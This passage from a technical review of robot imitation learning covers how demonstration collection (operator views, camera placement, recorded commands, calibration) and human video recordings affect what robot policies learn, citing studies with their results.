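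Long chunks may be part of the reason for the change, because the last action is a good guide to the next fiftieth of a second but a poor one to the next full second. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to type a seven-digit code on buttons that moved between episodes, then measured the error in predicting the number of buttons already pressed from the policies' internal features. From demonstrations to the policies' own attempts, this error grew by a factor of 7.2 for policies that predicted 10 actions and 2.9 for those that predicted 50. Predicting 50 actions and executing 10 also worked much better than predicting only 10, so part of the benefit comes from training to predict far ahead.

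History still misled policies on real robots. In four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key, policies given only the current image succeeded in 14.4% of attempts on average, and policies given a plain history succeeded in 12.8%. Some policies with history made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Training to predict past actions raised the average to 31.8%, but it did not help in the drawer task, where the arm pulls back the same way after finding an empty drawer as after a failed grasp. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) also found no clear benefit from predicting past actions alone.

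Sobol Mark and colleagues blame a lack of coverage, since demonstrations contain only a tiny share of the histories a robot can produce. Directly training the features to count the pressed buttons improved the count on unseen demonstrations. But on the policy's own attempts, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success at typing the code fell from 56% to 19%. Their method gives the policy the current image and a few past frames in which a vision-language model detected an important event, such as a drawer opening, so failed attempts between those events no longer make the input unfamiliar. This raised average success on the real robots to 53.6%, although someone has to specify the important events for each task.

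More demonstrations also helped eventually. In a mug-swapping task, adding demonstrations at first made the policy with a plain history worse, but with enough of them it performed as well as the policy that used selected frames.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

For vision-language-action models, the scene often makes the instruction unnecessary. If every recording of a kitchen with a drawer shows someone opening the drawer, a policy can predict the actions without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model with the instructions removed and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. The model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a robot follows instructions.

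*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models on new combinations of positions and colours that needed only familiar movements. One model, Being-H0.5, succeeded every time the instruction named the top object, but often grasped that object when the instruction named another. The instruction does have some effect inside such models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) located parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and of another model, GR00T N1.7, where action generation is sensitive to the instruction. *CofactVLA* (2026) proposes to strengthen this effect by estimating what the model would do in the same scene without an instruction, so that training can separate the influence of the words from that of the image.

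Large datasets alone have not solved the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets. Each laboratory tends to have its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a model can predict which tasks are likely from the background.

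Xing and colleagues measure this link by the information that the task-relevant factors $u$ (such as the instruction) share with the irrelevant ones $v$ (such as the viewpoint), relative to their total variety. For two equally large datasets with no instructions or viewpoints in common,

$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u) + H(v)} = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within each dataset, in bits. With one instruction and one viewpoint in each, $C = 0$ and the link is complete. With four equally common instructions and four viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and the measure falls to one third. But $I(u,v)$ itself is still one bit, because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from and rules out half the instructions. Breaking the link completely requires the datasets to overlap.

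An experiment on a real robot arm shows how much overlap can help. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The robot often performed the task that had been filmed from the current viewpoint instead of the one it was told to do, and succeeded in only 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour. Using software to generate each scene from the other viewpoint, without new demonstrations, raised success from 20% to 55%.

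More varied data can also make a robot rely more on the wrong cue. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but no two tasks shared a viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero for MiniVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, because every viewpoint now identified a task. More variety reduces reliance on the wrong cue when the relevant and irrelevant factors vary independently, for example when the same task appears in several rooms and the same room in several tasks. Xing and colleagues demonstrated this only in small, controlled datasets, and did not determine which shortcuts models learn from the full collection.

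## Collecting demonstrations that contain what the human acted on

Varying the viewpoints and scenes can help a policy ignore the wrong cues, but it can't supply a cue that the operator used and no sensor recorded. So the people collecting demonstrations also have to control what the operator can perceive.

Many robot demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot with a joystick, a headset or a second set of arms while a computer records the robot's observations and commands. Before collection starts, someone has to decide whether the operator will watch the robot directly or through its cameras, whether those cameras can move, which signals to record, and when to start recording.

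### Direct sight or the robot's camera feed

An operator standing next to the robot can judge depth, lean to see past obstacles and react without video delay. This tends to make the demonstrations smoother and easier to collect. But what the operator does can also depend on things outside the cameras' view.

Having operators work from the robot's camera feed removes most of these extra cues, but makes the work slower and less comfortable. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team, which collects robot data at AgiBot, measured the effect of delay in a simulated reaching task. When the target was 2 cm across, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the average time to reach it, from about 13 seconds to 26, and 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. Operators overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and then correct themselves, and the recordings include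 all of this. Reducing the delay below about 100 milliseconds brought little further benefit.

Operators worked for an average of 62 minutes before reporting discomfort with an ordinary screen, but only 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset. The headset average would have been lower if the team had not excluded two sessions of three and eight minutes as outliers. The team recommends screens for long shifts at a fixed station and headsets for tasks in which the operator has to move the viewpoint.

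*Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* tests how the operator's view affects the policy. Small wheeled robots, each with one front camera, push 28 boxes into a hole in the middle of an arena. One practised operator drove a robot with a joystick, sometimes alone and sometimes among nine others, while a computer recorded that robot's images and velocity commands. For the first dataset, about an hour of driving, the operator could see the whole arena. For the second, which was the same size, the operator saw only the live stream from the robot's camera.

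Every policy trained on the camera-only demonstrations cleared boxes substantially faster than its counterpart trained on demonstrations in which the operator could see the whole arena. An operator who can see the whole arena can turn straight towards a box behind the robot, but nothing in the robot's images indicates why. An operator with only the camera stream has to look around for the box first, which may be less efficient but is behaviour the policy can copy.

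The result comes from one operator, and each score is an average of three runs. Even with the restricted view, policies trained among moving robots did worse than those trained among parked ones, so the operator's extra information was not the main reason for that difference.

### Why the operator also has to search

The Maniformer team fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on block-task demonstrations from each of the three arrangements described in the first section, then ran 30 trials per policy:

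| How the operator worked | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the scene directly | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view and looked for the block before choosing | 100% | 60% |

Giving the operator the robot's view made almost no difference by itself, because the operator still chose an arm before the camera had shown the block. When the operator had to lean the robot over to find the block, the recording showed the block's position before the operator chose an arm. It also included the leaning movement, so the policy learned to lean the robot over to look for the block.

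The improvement in arm choice is too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 64 percentage points for the difference between the last two arrangements. The 20-point gain in task success is less certain, with only 30 trials per arrangement. If only attempts with the correct arm could succeed, the policies completed 10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 such attempts. In that case, searching would have corrected the choice of arm without improving the robot's grasping.

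A demonstration shows a real search only if the operator doesn't already know where the objects are. Someone else should place the objects while the operator isn't watching, and the recording should start before the operator begins to look. An operator who studies the scene before recording starts will act on information that the policy never receives.

### Cameras that move and policies that remember

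A robot can only search if its camera can move. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a two-armed robot with a camera mounted on a third arm that serves as its neck. The operator wears a headset that shows only what this camera has captured, and steers the camera by moving their head. The policy learns to predict the movements of the neck and both arms.

A moving head camera, a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras recorded the same demonstrations, so the researchers could train policies on different views of identical behaviour. The three tasks were taking an object out of a bag, moving a cup between shelves, and putting a lime in a pot before setting the pot on a trivet. The policy that used only the head camera had a success rate 45 percentage points higher, on average, than the one that used the chest and wrist cameras. In the cup task, for example, a shelf blocked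 the wrist camera's view, and the cup was not visible from the chest camera.

Adding the wrist cameras to the head camera reduced success by 18 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the head camera already showed everything the policy needed, since the operator had used only that view, and that the extra images gave the policy more to overfit to. The comparison favours the head camera because the operator chose every movement from its view. An operator who saw through the chest camera would have demonstrated the tasks differently, perhaps in a way that a policy with that camera could copy.

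Headsets cause motion sickness when the picture lags behind the wearer's head, and a robot's neck is slow. The researchers therefore build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the camera's colour and depth data. The headset draws its picture from this model, so the picture updates as soon as the operator's head moves, while the neck catches up. Eight first-time users compared this with ordinary video from the robot. They reported much less motion sickness with the drawn picture, and six preferred it, although the demonstrations took slightly longer. The drawn picture is less detailed than video, which makes fine work harder and means that the operator and the policy still see slightly different images.

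Searching usually requires memory as well, because a robot that forgets where it has looked may look there again. In *ActiveArena*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the need for viewpoint control and memory on 35 simulated tasks in which the opening view never contains enough information. Their best policy, which could move the robot's head and torso and received 12 past frames, succeeded in 63% of attempts in familiar settings. Without viewpoint control it succeeded in 0.3%, and in nearly all of its failures at least one object it needed never came into view. A policy with viewpoint control but no memory succeeded in 27%.

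How the robot chose which frames to keep also mattered. Saving a frame whenever the policy predicted that a new subtask had begun gave 28%, much worse than saving one after every action chunk. Having a separate planning model select the frames gave 61%. Event-based frames also succeeded in the previous section, so selecting important moments seems to work when the detector is reliable.

These tasks were designed to be impossible from a fixed view, so they exaggerate the benefit for ordinary work. *HALOMI* (2026) found that disabling a humanoid robot's neck reduced success from 80% to 10% in a task that involved finding a basket for a towel. But when the object was already in view, *Imitation Learning for Active Neck Motion Enabling Robot Manipulation* (2025) found success rates of around 90% with or without neck movement. A fixed camera is simpler and is probably good enough when it can see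 everything the operator needs to see.

### Matching the operator's display to the policy's input

An operator's display can also emphasise different things than the policy's input does. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* describes PointHand, an interface that can replace the picture of a robot hand with a few points at the fingertips and joints, so that the operator can see the object a solid hand would hide.

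In a simulated task, 18 novices used the hand to put a mug in a box, six on each of three displays. One display showed the hand's real shape. The other two showed 11 points, with one highlighting all of them and the other highlighting only the five on the thumb and index finger. Four experts also did the task, using the display with the real shape. Each participant made 100 attempts, for a total of 2,200.

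The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One received a dense cloud of points measured from the whole scene, together with the hand's joint readings. The other received only the 11 hand points and two points on the mug. These are the shares of test episodes in which the policies finished within 400 time steps:

| Operators and display | Successful demonstrations | Policy with scene cloud | Policy with hand and mug points |
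|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand shape | 320/600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all points highlighted | 352/600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 441/600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real hand shape | 360/400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Highlighting the thumb and index finger produced the most successful novice demonstrations. Policies trained on these demonstrations were the worst of the novice-trained policies when the input was the scene cloud, but the best when it was the hand and mug points. Switching to the hand and mug points raised their success rate for all five random samples of demonstrations, by 11 percentage points on average. Showing operators the same points as the policy was not enough to produce this gain, because policies trained on demonstrations with all points highlighted did not benefit from the switch.

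The reversal in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. With the hand and mug points as input, the best novice display led the next by only one percentage point, and each display had only six users. The two policies also used different networks, and the one with fewer points relied on an idealised detector to locate the mug. The choice of display had a larger effect on the operators, who completed 121 more demonstrations with the best display than with the real hand shape. Choosing the display and the policy's input together makes sense, but this experiment is too small to establish which pair is best.

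### Giving a driving program less information

A program can be made to ignore information it has, which is hard for people, so simulated driving allows a cleaner test. In *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), the demonstrator is a rule-based program in the driving simulator CARLA. It reads the exact positions and speeds of all road users from the simulator, while the policy that copies it has only a camera and a laser scanner.

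The researchers first limited what the program could respond to. It now ignores road users that are not visible to the policy's camera given the weather and time of day, and stops only for traffic lights within the camera's view. The policy does not receive speed limits, so the program also matches the speed of nearby traffic when that is lower than the limit.

They then made the program drive as if its information were less certain. The original braked only when it calculated a collision from exact speeds, so it could pass very close to other cars. The new version also brakes for visible hazards nearby, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves larger gaps when turning across oncoming traffic. A policy that can only estimate speeds from its sensors has a better chance of copying these decisions safely.

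The same policy network, trained on the same amount of data, drove better when it copied the modified program instead of the original. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. On routes of about 2 km, the policy's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, averaged over three training runs. On a benchmark with routes of about 150 m, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9, perhaps because the policy has less time to make a mistake on a short route. The two programs' own scores were nearly the same (73 for both on the long routes, and 97.0 for the original and 96.8 for the modified version on the short ones), so a difference in their driving ability does not explain the improvement.

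Giving the learner more information can also reduce a mismatch. The program follows a detailed route, but the policy originally received only a single point to aim for. In a later version of the network, providing the previous, current and next points raised the score from 40.7 to 42.1 on the long routes and from 87.3 to 89.3 on the short ones.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with human demonstrators. An experimenter cannot make a driver unaware of a pedestrian the driver has seen, but a teleoperator can work from the policy's camera images and follow instructions to slow down when those images are poor.

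### Recording commands as well as movements

ACT learns to predict the operator's commands, because the positions that the arm actually reached do not show how hard it was pushing.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the choice on low-cost arms without force sensors. They trained versions of $\pi_0$ that received and predicted different combinations of the executed positions and the operator's commands:

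| Input besides images | Predicted action | Press a stiff button | Insert a plug, holes hidden | Wipe off all the ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed positions | Executed positions | 0/20 | 0/20 | 1/20 |
| Executed positions | Commands | 18/20 | 8/20 | 4/20 |
| Executed positions and commands | Commands | 20/20 | 16/20 | 18/20 |

A policy that copied executed positions moved to the button and stopped, because the demonstrator's gripper had stopped there. A policy that predicted the demonstrator's commands instead pushed the button. Adding past commands to the input helped the policy time its push, because the gap between command and movement indicates how much resistance the arm is meeting. With the plug, for example, the gap helps the policy tell hitting the faceplate from sliding into the socket.

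In slow, rigid contact, this gap closely tracked the measured force. But the force for a given gap changed by up to 81% between two arm poses, so the gap is not a calibrated measure of force. Friction, delay and the weight of the load also affect the gap.

The operators in this experiment had information that the policy lacked, yet the policy still did well at sorting objects by weight. Operators used side views for the hidden plug and for wiping, and the researchers told them the weights when they sorted identical-looking objects of 50 g and 350 g. The policy received neither. But a heavy object makes the arm lag further behind its command during lifting, so the weight could be inferred from the lag before the robot had to choose a bin. A policy that received both the arm's motion and its past commands sorted 48 of 49 objects correctly. A policy that predicted commands without receiving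 past ones sorted 28 of 45 correctly, not much better than guessing.

The policy needed nine time steps of past positions and commands to recognise the weight. With only one step, it sorted 18 of 30 correctly. The same nine steps reduced success from 16 of 20 to 12 with the hidden plug, and from 19 to 12 with a visible one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy following past trends instead of the current alignment, similar to the copying of previous actions described in the last section. Recording both positions and commands is still worthwhile, because the engineer can decide later how much history to use but can't recover commands that weren't recorded.

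### Calibration and copied detours

Even a complete recording can cause a policy to make errors if the same numbers mean different things on different robots. Robots measure each joint's angle from a reference position, called its zero. If the zeros on two robots differ by 4°, the same pose reads as 30° on one and 34° on the other.

When the action is a target angle, the error is in both the input and the label. When the action is a change in angle, a constant error $b$ cancels out of the label:

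$$(q_{t+1} + b) - (q_t + b) = q_{t+1} - q_t.$$

The input still contains the error. Maniformer used changes in angle for this reason, although ACT had worked better with target positions. ACT's tests used a single robot system, while Maniformer was meant to combine data from many robots.

One experiment measured how much error $\pi_{0.5}$ could tolerate in a task of handing a test tube from one arm to the other and inserting it into a rack. Each training set had 100 demonstrations, some with artificial offsets added to the joint readings. With no offsets, the policy completed the handover and insertion in 63.3% of trials. With offsets in 75 demonstrations, it did just as well, at 66.7%. When all 100 had offsets, success fell to 26.7%, or to 20% if the offsets averaged zero. A minority of demonstrations that match the robot in use therefore seems to be enough, at least for this task.

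A calibration error on the robot that runs the policy was much worse, and all 30 trials failed. The team recommends saving the calibration version with each recording and checking every joint at a reference pose before running a policy.

Policies also copy the operator's unnecessary movements. In another experiment, the team replaced up to 80 of 100 block-moving demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. This lengthened the demonstrators' average wrist path by 0.215 m and the trained policy's path by 0.194 m, about 90% as much. The policy reproduced only about 45% of the added jerkiness. The robot took 32.6 seconds to finish, up from 25.3.

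Looking for a block makes the path longer, so a filter that keeps only the shortest demonstrations could remove the searches and bring back the original problem. The team advises keeping movements that gather information or avoid obstacles, and fixing the delays and awkward controls that cause unnecessary ones.

### Checking the recorded feed before collecting

Checking whether a person can do the task from the recorded feed alone takes little effort and can reveal many of these problems before collection starts. The Maniformer team points out that restricting operators to the recorded images makes it easier to find decisions that those images do not support.

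Someone else arranges the scene out of the operator's sight. The operator then controls the robot using only the images the policy will receive, from the same cameras and at the same resolution, and cannot hear the room. The resolution is easy to overlook, and in the box-pushing study the policy's images were only 96 by 72 pixels.

If the task includes a choice between two equally likely options, an operator who is guessing would make ten correct choices in a row only about once in 1,000 tests. If the operator does no better than guessing, the setup needs another camera, a demonstrated search or some other source for the missing cue.

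People can act on what they saw a minute ago, which is no longer in the input of many policies. To test for this, one can stop the recording just before a decision and show a second person only the frames the policy would have at that moment. If that person cannot tell what to do next, the policy needs a longer history or some other record of earlier events.

A setup can fail the check and still work, because a policy may use signals that a person cannot read from video. The operators who sorted objects by weight would have failed, although the policy could detect the weight from the arm's lag. Plotting such signals next to the video makes the check fairer. Passing shows that the cue is in the feed, but a person may find it far more easily than a network trained on 100 demonstrations.

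## Using recordings of people instead of robots

Teleoperation requires a robot at every data collection site and an operator who can control it. Controlling a mobile robot means coordinating its arms, torso, head and base at once. People do the same tasks far more easily with their own hands, in their own kitchens and workplaces, so many developers now record people instead.

Some demonstrators wear a head-mounted camera and work with bare hands. Others hold or wear grippers built like the robot's and fitted with cameras, so the tool and the close-up view already match. Ordinary video needs no special equipment, and there is far more of it than there is data recorded for robots.

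None of these recordings contains robot commands. The camera is on a person's head or a tripod, the body in view is usually human, and most of the equipment doesn't record touch or force.

### Two mappings and one grasp

Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, divide the problem into two translations. The *record mapping* $g_R$ goes from the observations $z$ and actions $a$ that the demonstrator experienced to the ones in the dataset. The *embodiment mapping* $g_E$ goes from the dataset to what the robot would observe and do:

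$$(z,a)_{\text{person}} \xrightarrow{\;g_R\;} (z,a)_{\text{dataset}} \xrightarrow{\;g_E\;} (z,a)_{\text{robot}}.$$

In teleoperation, the embodiment mapping is the identity, meaning it changes nothing, because the images and commands in the dataset are already the robot's. The record mapping still loses information when the operator sees something that no sensor records, as in the block task.

Suppose a woman wearing a head camera picks up a full mug by its handle. She feels the mug's weight and the handle pressing against her fingers, and tightens her grip when the mug starts to slip. The recording contains the video and an estimate of where her hand was in each frame. It has no measurements of pressure, weight or slip, and her fingers hide the part of the handle they touch. Later processing can recover this missing information only if the rest of the recording contains evidence of it.

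The embodiment mapping then has to map the motion of five fingers onto two jaws and choose a posture for an arm with different joints. It also has to account for the robot's camera, which will be in a different place and show a gripper instead of a hand. Finally, it has to convert recorded positions into commands. If the woman's fingers stop 12 mm apart on the handle, a gripper commanded to close to 12 mm will touch the handle but barely press on it. A command of 8 mm might hold the mug, but the recording contains only the 12 mm position. The same problem caused the policy in the previous section to stop when it reached the stiff button.

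| Recording | What the record mapping loses | What the embodiment mapping must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation through the robot's cameras | What the operator already knew | Nothing |
| Instrumented gripper with matching cameras | Force, unless the gripper measures it | Arm and body posture, commands, matching head view |
| Head camera and bare hands | Force, touch, fingers hidden from view | Posture, commands, head view, a gripper in place of a hand |
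| Ordinary video | Force, touch, hidden fingers, exact distances | Posture, commands, a gripper in place of a hand, a new viewpoint |

### Retargeting the motion to a robot's body

*Retargeting* means finding robot motions that correspond to a person's. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-UMI*, do this for a mobile robot with two arms. The demonstrator wears a headset and two grippers that match the robot's in shape, appearance and camera position. The equipment records images, depth, the opening of each gripper, and the positions of the head and grippers. Software then converts each recording in three steps:

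1. It combines the depth images into a three-dimensional model of the scene and removes whatever moved, since the robot has to be able to touch those objects.
2. It finds joint angles and base positions that put the robot's head and grippers where the person's were, while keeping the rest of the body away from the modelled surfaces.
3. It slows the motion down and converts positions into commands.

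For the last step, Liu and colleagues measure how many time steps $k_i$ each joint $i$ lags behind its command. They then set the command at time $t$ to the position the joint should reach $k_i$ steps later, $a_{t,i} = \hat q_{t+k_i,\,i}$.

Policies for three tasks were trained on 100 to 219 human demonstrations each, with no robot demonstrations. Average task progress, scored by stages completed, was about 13% when the retargeting ignored the scene and 78% when it took the scene into account. In one task the robot had to reach into a deep box, and without the scene model its elbow hit the rim and it made no progress. The demonstrators had lifted their elbows over the rim, but the equipment had recorded only their heads and hands.

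Using each joint's next position as its command, without the measured delays, reduced average progress by 24 points. When the policy predicted positions for the head and grippers and a separate controller chose the posture, progress was only 25% because the controller often steered the body into obstacles.

### Hands and viewpoints that do not match

A policy trained on video of bare hands has to act on images that contain a gripper. *Manipulator-Independent Representations for Visual Imitation* (Zhou, Aytar and Bousmalis, 2021) describes earlier attempts to deal with this. One cropped the hand out of the picture, and another used an image-translation network to make human video look like robot video. A more direct repainting method outlines the hand in each frame, fills in the background and draws a gripper in the same pose, but repainting requires guessing what the hand was hiding.

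Their own method uses a shared *embedding*, a list of numbers computed from each image that should come out similar whenever the task is at the same stage, whoever is doing it. They simulated each movement in two versions, one with a visible arm and randomised appearance, and one with an invisible arm, so that the objects seemed to move by themselves. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of frame $i$ in one version and $\bar x_k$ that of frame $k$ in the other. The network learns to minimise

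$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\,\log\frac{\exp(x_i^\top \bar x_k)}{\sum_j \exp(x_i^\top \bar x_j)}, \qquad p_{ik}\propto e^{-|i-k|}.$$

Far from the ends of a recording, the loss gives the matching frame a weight of 0.46 and each of its neighbours 0.17. An older loss put all the weight on the exact match, so it penalised confusing a frame with the next one as heavily as confusing it with one 50 frames away. A second pair of versions differed only in how the arm looked, so that the embedding kept the arm's rough position. The network also learned to predict the actions that lead from one image to another.

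The robot then used reinforcement learning to make the embeddings of its own images follow those of a demonstration. It could copy a human hand this way, although the network's training data contained no hands. The embedding describes the objects as well as the arm, so a robot that drops a block can be rewarded for picking it up again rather than for continuing along the hand's path. Unlike cloning, this method requires the robot to practise.

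In *Pixel-UMI* the grippers match, so the main visual problem is the viewpoint. A person can lean into a refrigerator in a way that the robot cannot, and the robot's head camera then gets a different view from the one in training. Liu and colleagues hide a camera's images from the policy on some training steps, more often when the retargeted camera position was far from the person's. They rank these errors from 0 to 1, averaging the ranks for position and rotation, and hide the images with probability

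$$0.9\left(\frac{r-0.8}{0.2}\right)^2 \quad\text{for a rank } r>0.8,$$

and never for lower ranks. A view at rank 0.9 is therefore hidden 22.5% of the time.

This raised average progress from 78% to 92%. Removing the head camera would also have removed the mismatch, but with only the wrist cameras, progress fell from 82.5% to 20% on a task where the robot had to avoid a chair. The wrist cameras could not always see the chair.

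### Recovering contact from ordinary video

Copying finger positions from a video can make a robot's fingers pass through the object or drop it. A physics simulator can help supply the forces that the video doesn't show. Software first reconstructs the object's shape and the paths of the object and the hand. A simulated robot hand then practises by reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping the object close to its reconstructed path. This produces a sequence of robot commands that has the same effect on the object as the person's hand did, and a policy can clone it like any other demonstration.

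*Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reinforcement learning with a search. The program simulates many random variations of the commands, shifts the commands towards the variations that follow the video best, and gradually narrows their range.

The reconstructions are noisy, and the first frame may put the fingers beside the object instead of around it. The program therefore holds the object still at the start while the hand finds a grip. It also pushes the object at random, so that the search favours firm grips over poses in which the object happens to balance. Finally, it penalises failures to pick up or put down the object at the right moment.

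On 655 reconstructed clips, this raised the share of successful conversions from 25% to 71%, and the initial hold alone raised it to 66%. To count as a success, the simulated object only had to stay within 10 cm and about 29° of its reconstructed path on average. On cleaner motion-capture recordings, the original search succeeded 72% of the time and the improved one 81%, so errors in the video reconstruction probably caused many of the failures on the clips. The team also ran ten of the converted motions on real robot hands, after aligning the starting positions manually. These were replays, so they don't show how well a policy trained on such data would perform when something moves.

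Most internet video is unusable for this purpose. Paliwal and colleagues sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection already selected for hands touching objects. Only 187 contained meaningful manipulation, and 83 (4%) passed all their checks. Even in the usable clips, footage from a single camera often doesn't show whether a finger is touching an object or just in front of it.

### Adding a little robot data

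Another approach is to help people demonstrate motions that the robot can perform. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, first record a robot following random paths. From these data, one network learns to infer the command that takes the robot from one pose to the next, and another learns to predict where a command will take it. For each step of a human demonstration, the first network infers a command and the second predicts the resulting pose $\tilde p$. The *feasibility* of the step compares this with the pose $p$ that the person demonstrated:

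$$f = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\tilde p_d - p_d|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where the sum covers three coordinates of position and three of rotation, and $\sigma$ sets how strict the test is. If the person moves faster than the robot can, the prediction falls short and $f$ drops.

Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks with a hand-held gripper, first without feedback and then with one kind of feedback, five people to each kind. The gripper's handle could vibrate during an infeasible motion, a screen could show the problem afterwards, or the person could get both. These are the success rates of the robots trained on the demonstrations:

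| Feedback | Insert a peg | Trace a circle five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Vibration worked better for tracing, where the main problem was moving too fast and people could slow down at once. The screen worked better for the peg, where it helped people move more consistently. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone did the version without feedback first. The policies trained with feedback also gave no weight to infeasible steps. This made almost no difference with the full dataset, but with half the data it raised the success rate for peg insertion from 32% to 76%.

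This feedback covers the motion of the gripper but not how hard it squeezes, so it does not replace touch. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained only on human demonstrations averaged just 7% progress at folding a box and hanging up a jacket. They then had an operator correct the robot while it worked, and added 60 successful corrected attempts per task to the training data. This raised average progress to 51%, and a second round raised it to 80%.

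A policy trained only on the corrected robot attempts reached 73%, so by then the human recordings were contributing little directly. They had helped earlier, because successful robot demonstrations of these tasks are hard to collect without a policy that already makes roughly the right movements.

### Copying the purpose when the objects change

All these methods try to preserve either the person's motion or its effect on particular objects. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, test what happens when the robot's scene differs from the person's. The robot receives a video of a person doing a task, or for some models a detailed written description of the video, and has to do the same in its own scene. There are four levels:

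| Level | What differs in the robot's scene | Example, if the person fills a cup from a teapot | Success on real robots | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing important | Same teapot and cup in the same places | 42% | 58% |
| L1 | Positions | The cup is on the other side of the table | 42% | 55% |
| L2 | Appearance or shape | A glass teapot and a mug with a handle | 39% | 37% |
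| L3 | Function | A water tap instead of a teapot | 29% | 54% |

At L3, no method of retargeting the person's hand motion can produce the right robot motion, because tilting a teapot and turning on a tap are different movements. The robot has to work out that the purpose was to fill the cup.

The dataset pairs each human video with robot recordings of the same task. It contains about 11,700 real pairs and 10,000 simulated ones. The success rates in the table come from models that first trained on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, with the same amount of data in each case, and then on ten robot demonstrations of each of five new tasks.

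Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, in fifteen versions, and describe performance as collapsing at L3. The evidence comes from the four models they ran on real robots. XSkill, a method that learns skills common to human and robot video, fell from 56% at L2 to 29% at L3, while ACT did not fall. In simulation, performance was lowest at L2 rather than L3, partly because the simulated L2 also changed which arm the robot had to use. Simulated substitutes can also be easier, since the robot can often handle them with a movement it already knows. The real-robot result is more relevant, but it is based on only five tasks with one substitution each.

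The headline figure of 13% is the best success rate in simulation on new tasks without any robot demonstrations, averaged over all four levels. On real robots, human judges scored XSkill at 29% in that setting, and the four models on average did no worse at L3 than at L0.

To check whether the models used the video, the researchers also swapped in one of an unrelated task. ACT's success rate on familiar simulated tasks fell from 81% to 30%, and Diffusion Policy's fell from 67% to zero. ACT still did the original task in some attempts, presumably because the objects on the table indicated what to do.

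### Transfer that appears with more varied robot data

Human recordings become more useful when a model has already been trained on varied robot data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the company Physical Intelligence, treats the person as one more kind of robot. Demonstrators wore a head camera and, in most tests, two wrist cameras. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and used the palm and two fingers to define a position and direction, like those of a robot's gripper. Changes in this position and direction were used as the actions. The researchers did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the model learned from robot data alone when to close the gripper.

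They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on an equal mix of human recordings and robot demonstrations of the most similar task. Each test included something that only the human recordings showed:

| Task | New in the human recordings | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
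| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

Three to five hours of human recordings per task were enough for these gains, but only after varied pretraining. The team repeated the experiment with models pretrained on different shares of the available combinations of scenes and tasks. Human recordings did not help models pretrained on none or a quarter of the combinations, but they substantially helped those pretrained on three quarters or more. Adding data from other kinds of robot increased the benefit. On the dresser task, human recordings may have made the less pretrained models worse.

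Human recordings were nearly as useful as a comparable amount of data from the target robot for the egg and dresser tasks, but robot data were much better for clearing the table. The human recordings were also unusually convenient, since the demonstrators repeated set tasks and kept their hands in the camera's view.

Later work used more human video. *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours from head-mounted cameras and found that each doubling reduced the error in predicting human actions by about the same amount. This error also predicted how well real robots performed. The method still needed a small set of matched human and robot recordings. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data fixed while increasing the human video from zero to 7,831 hours, and success on four real tasks rose with each increase. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that the variety of the human data matters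 as well as the number of hours.

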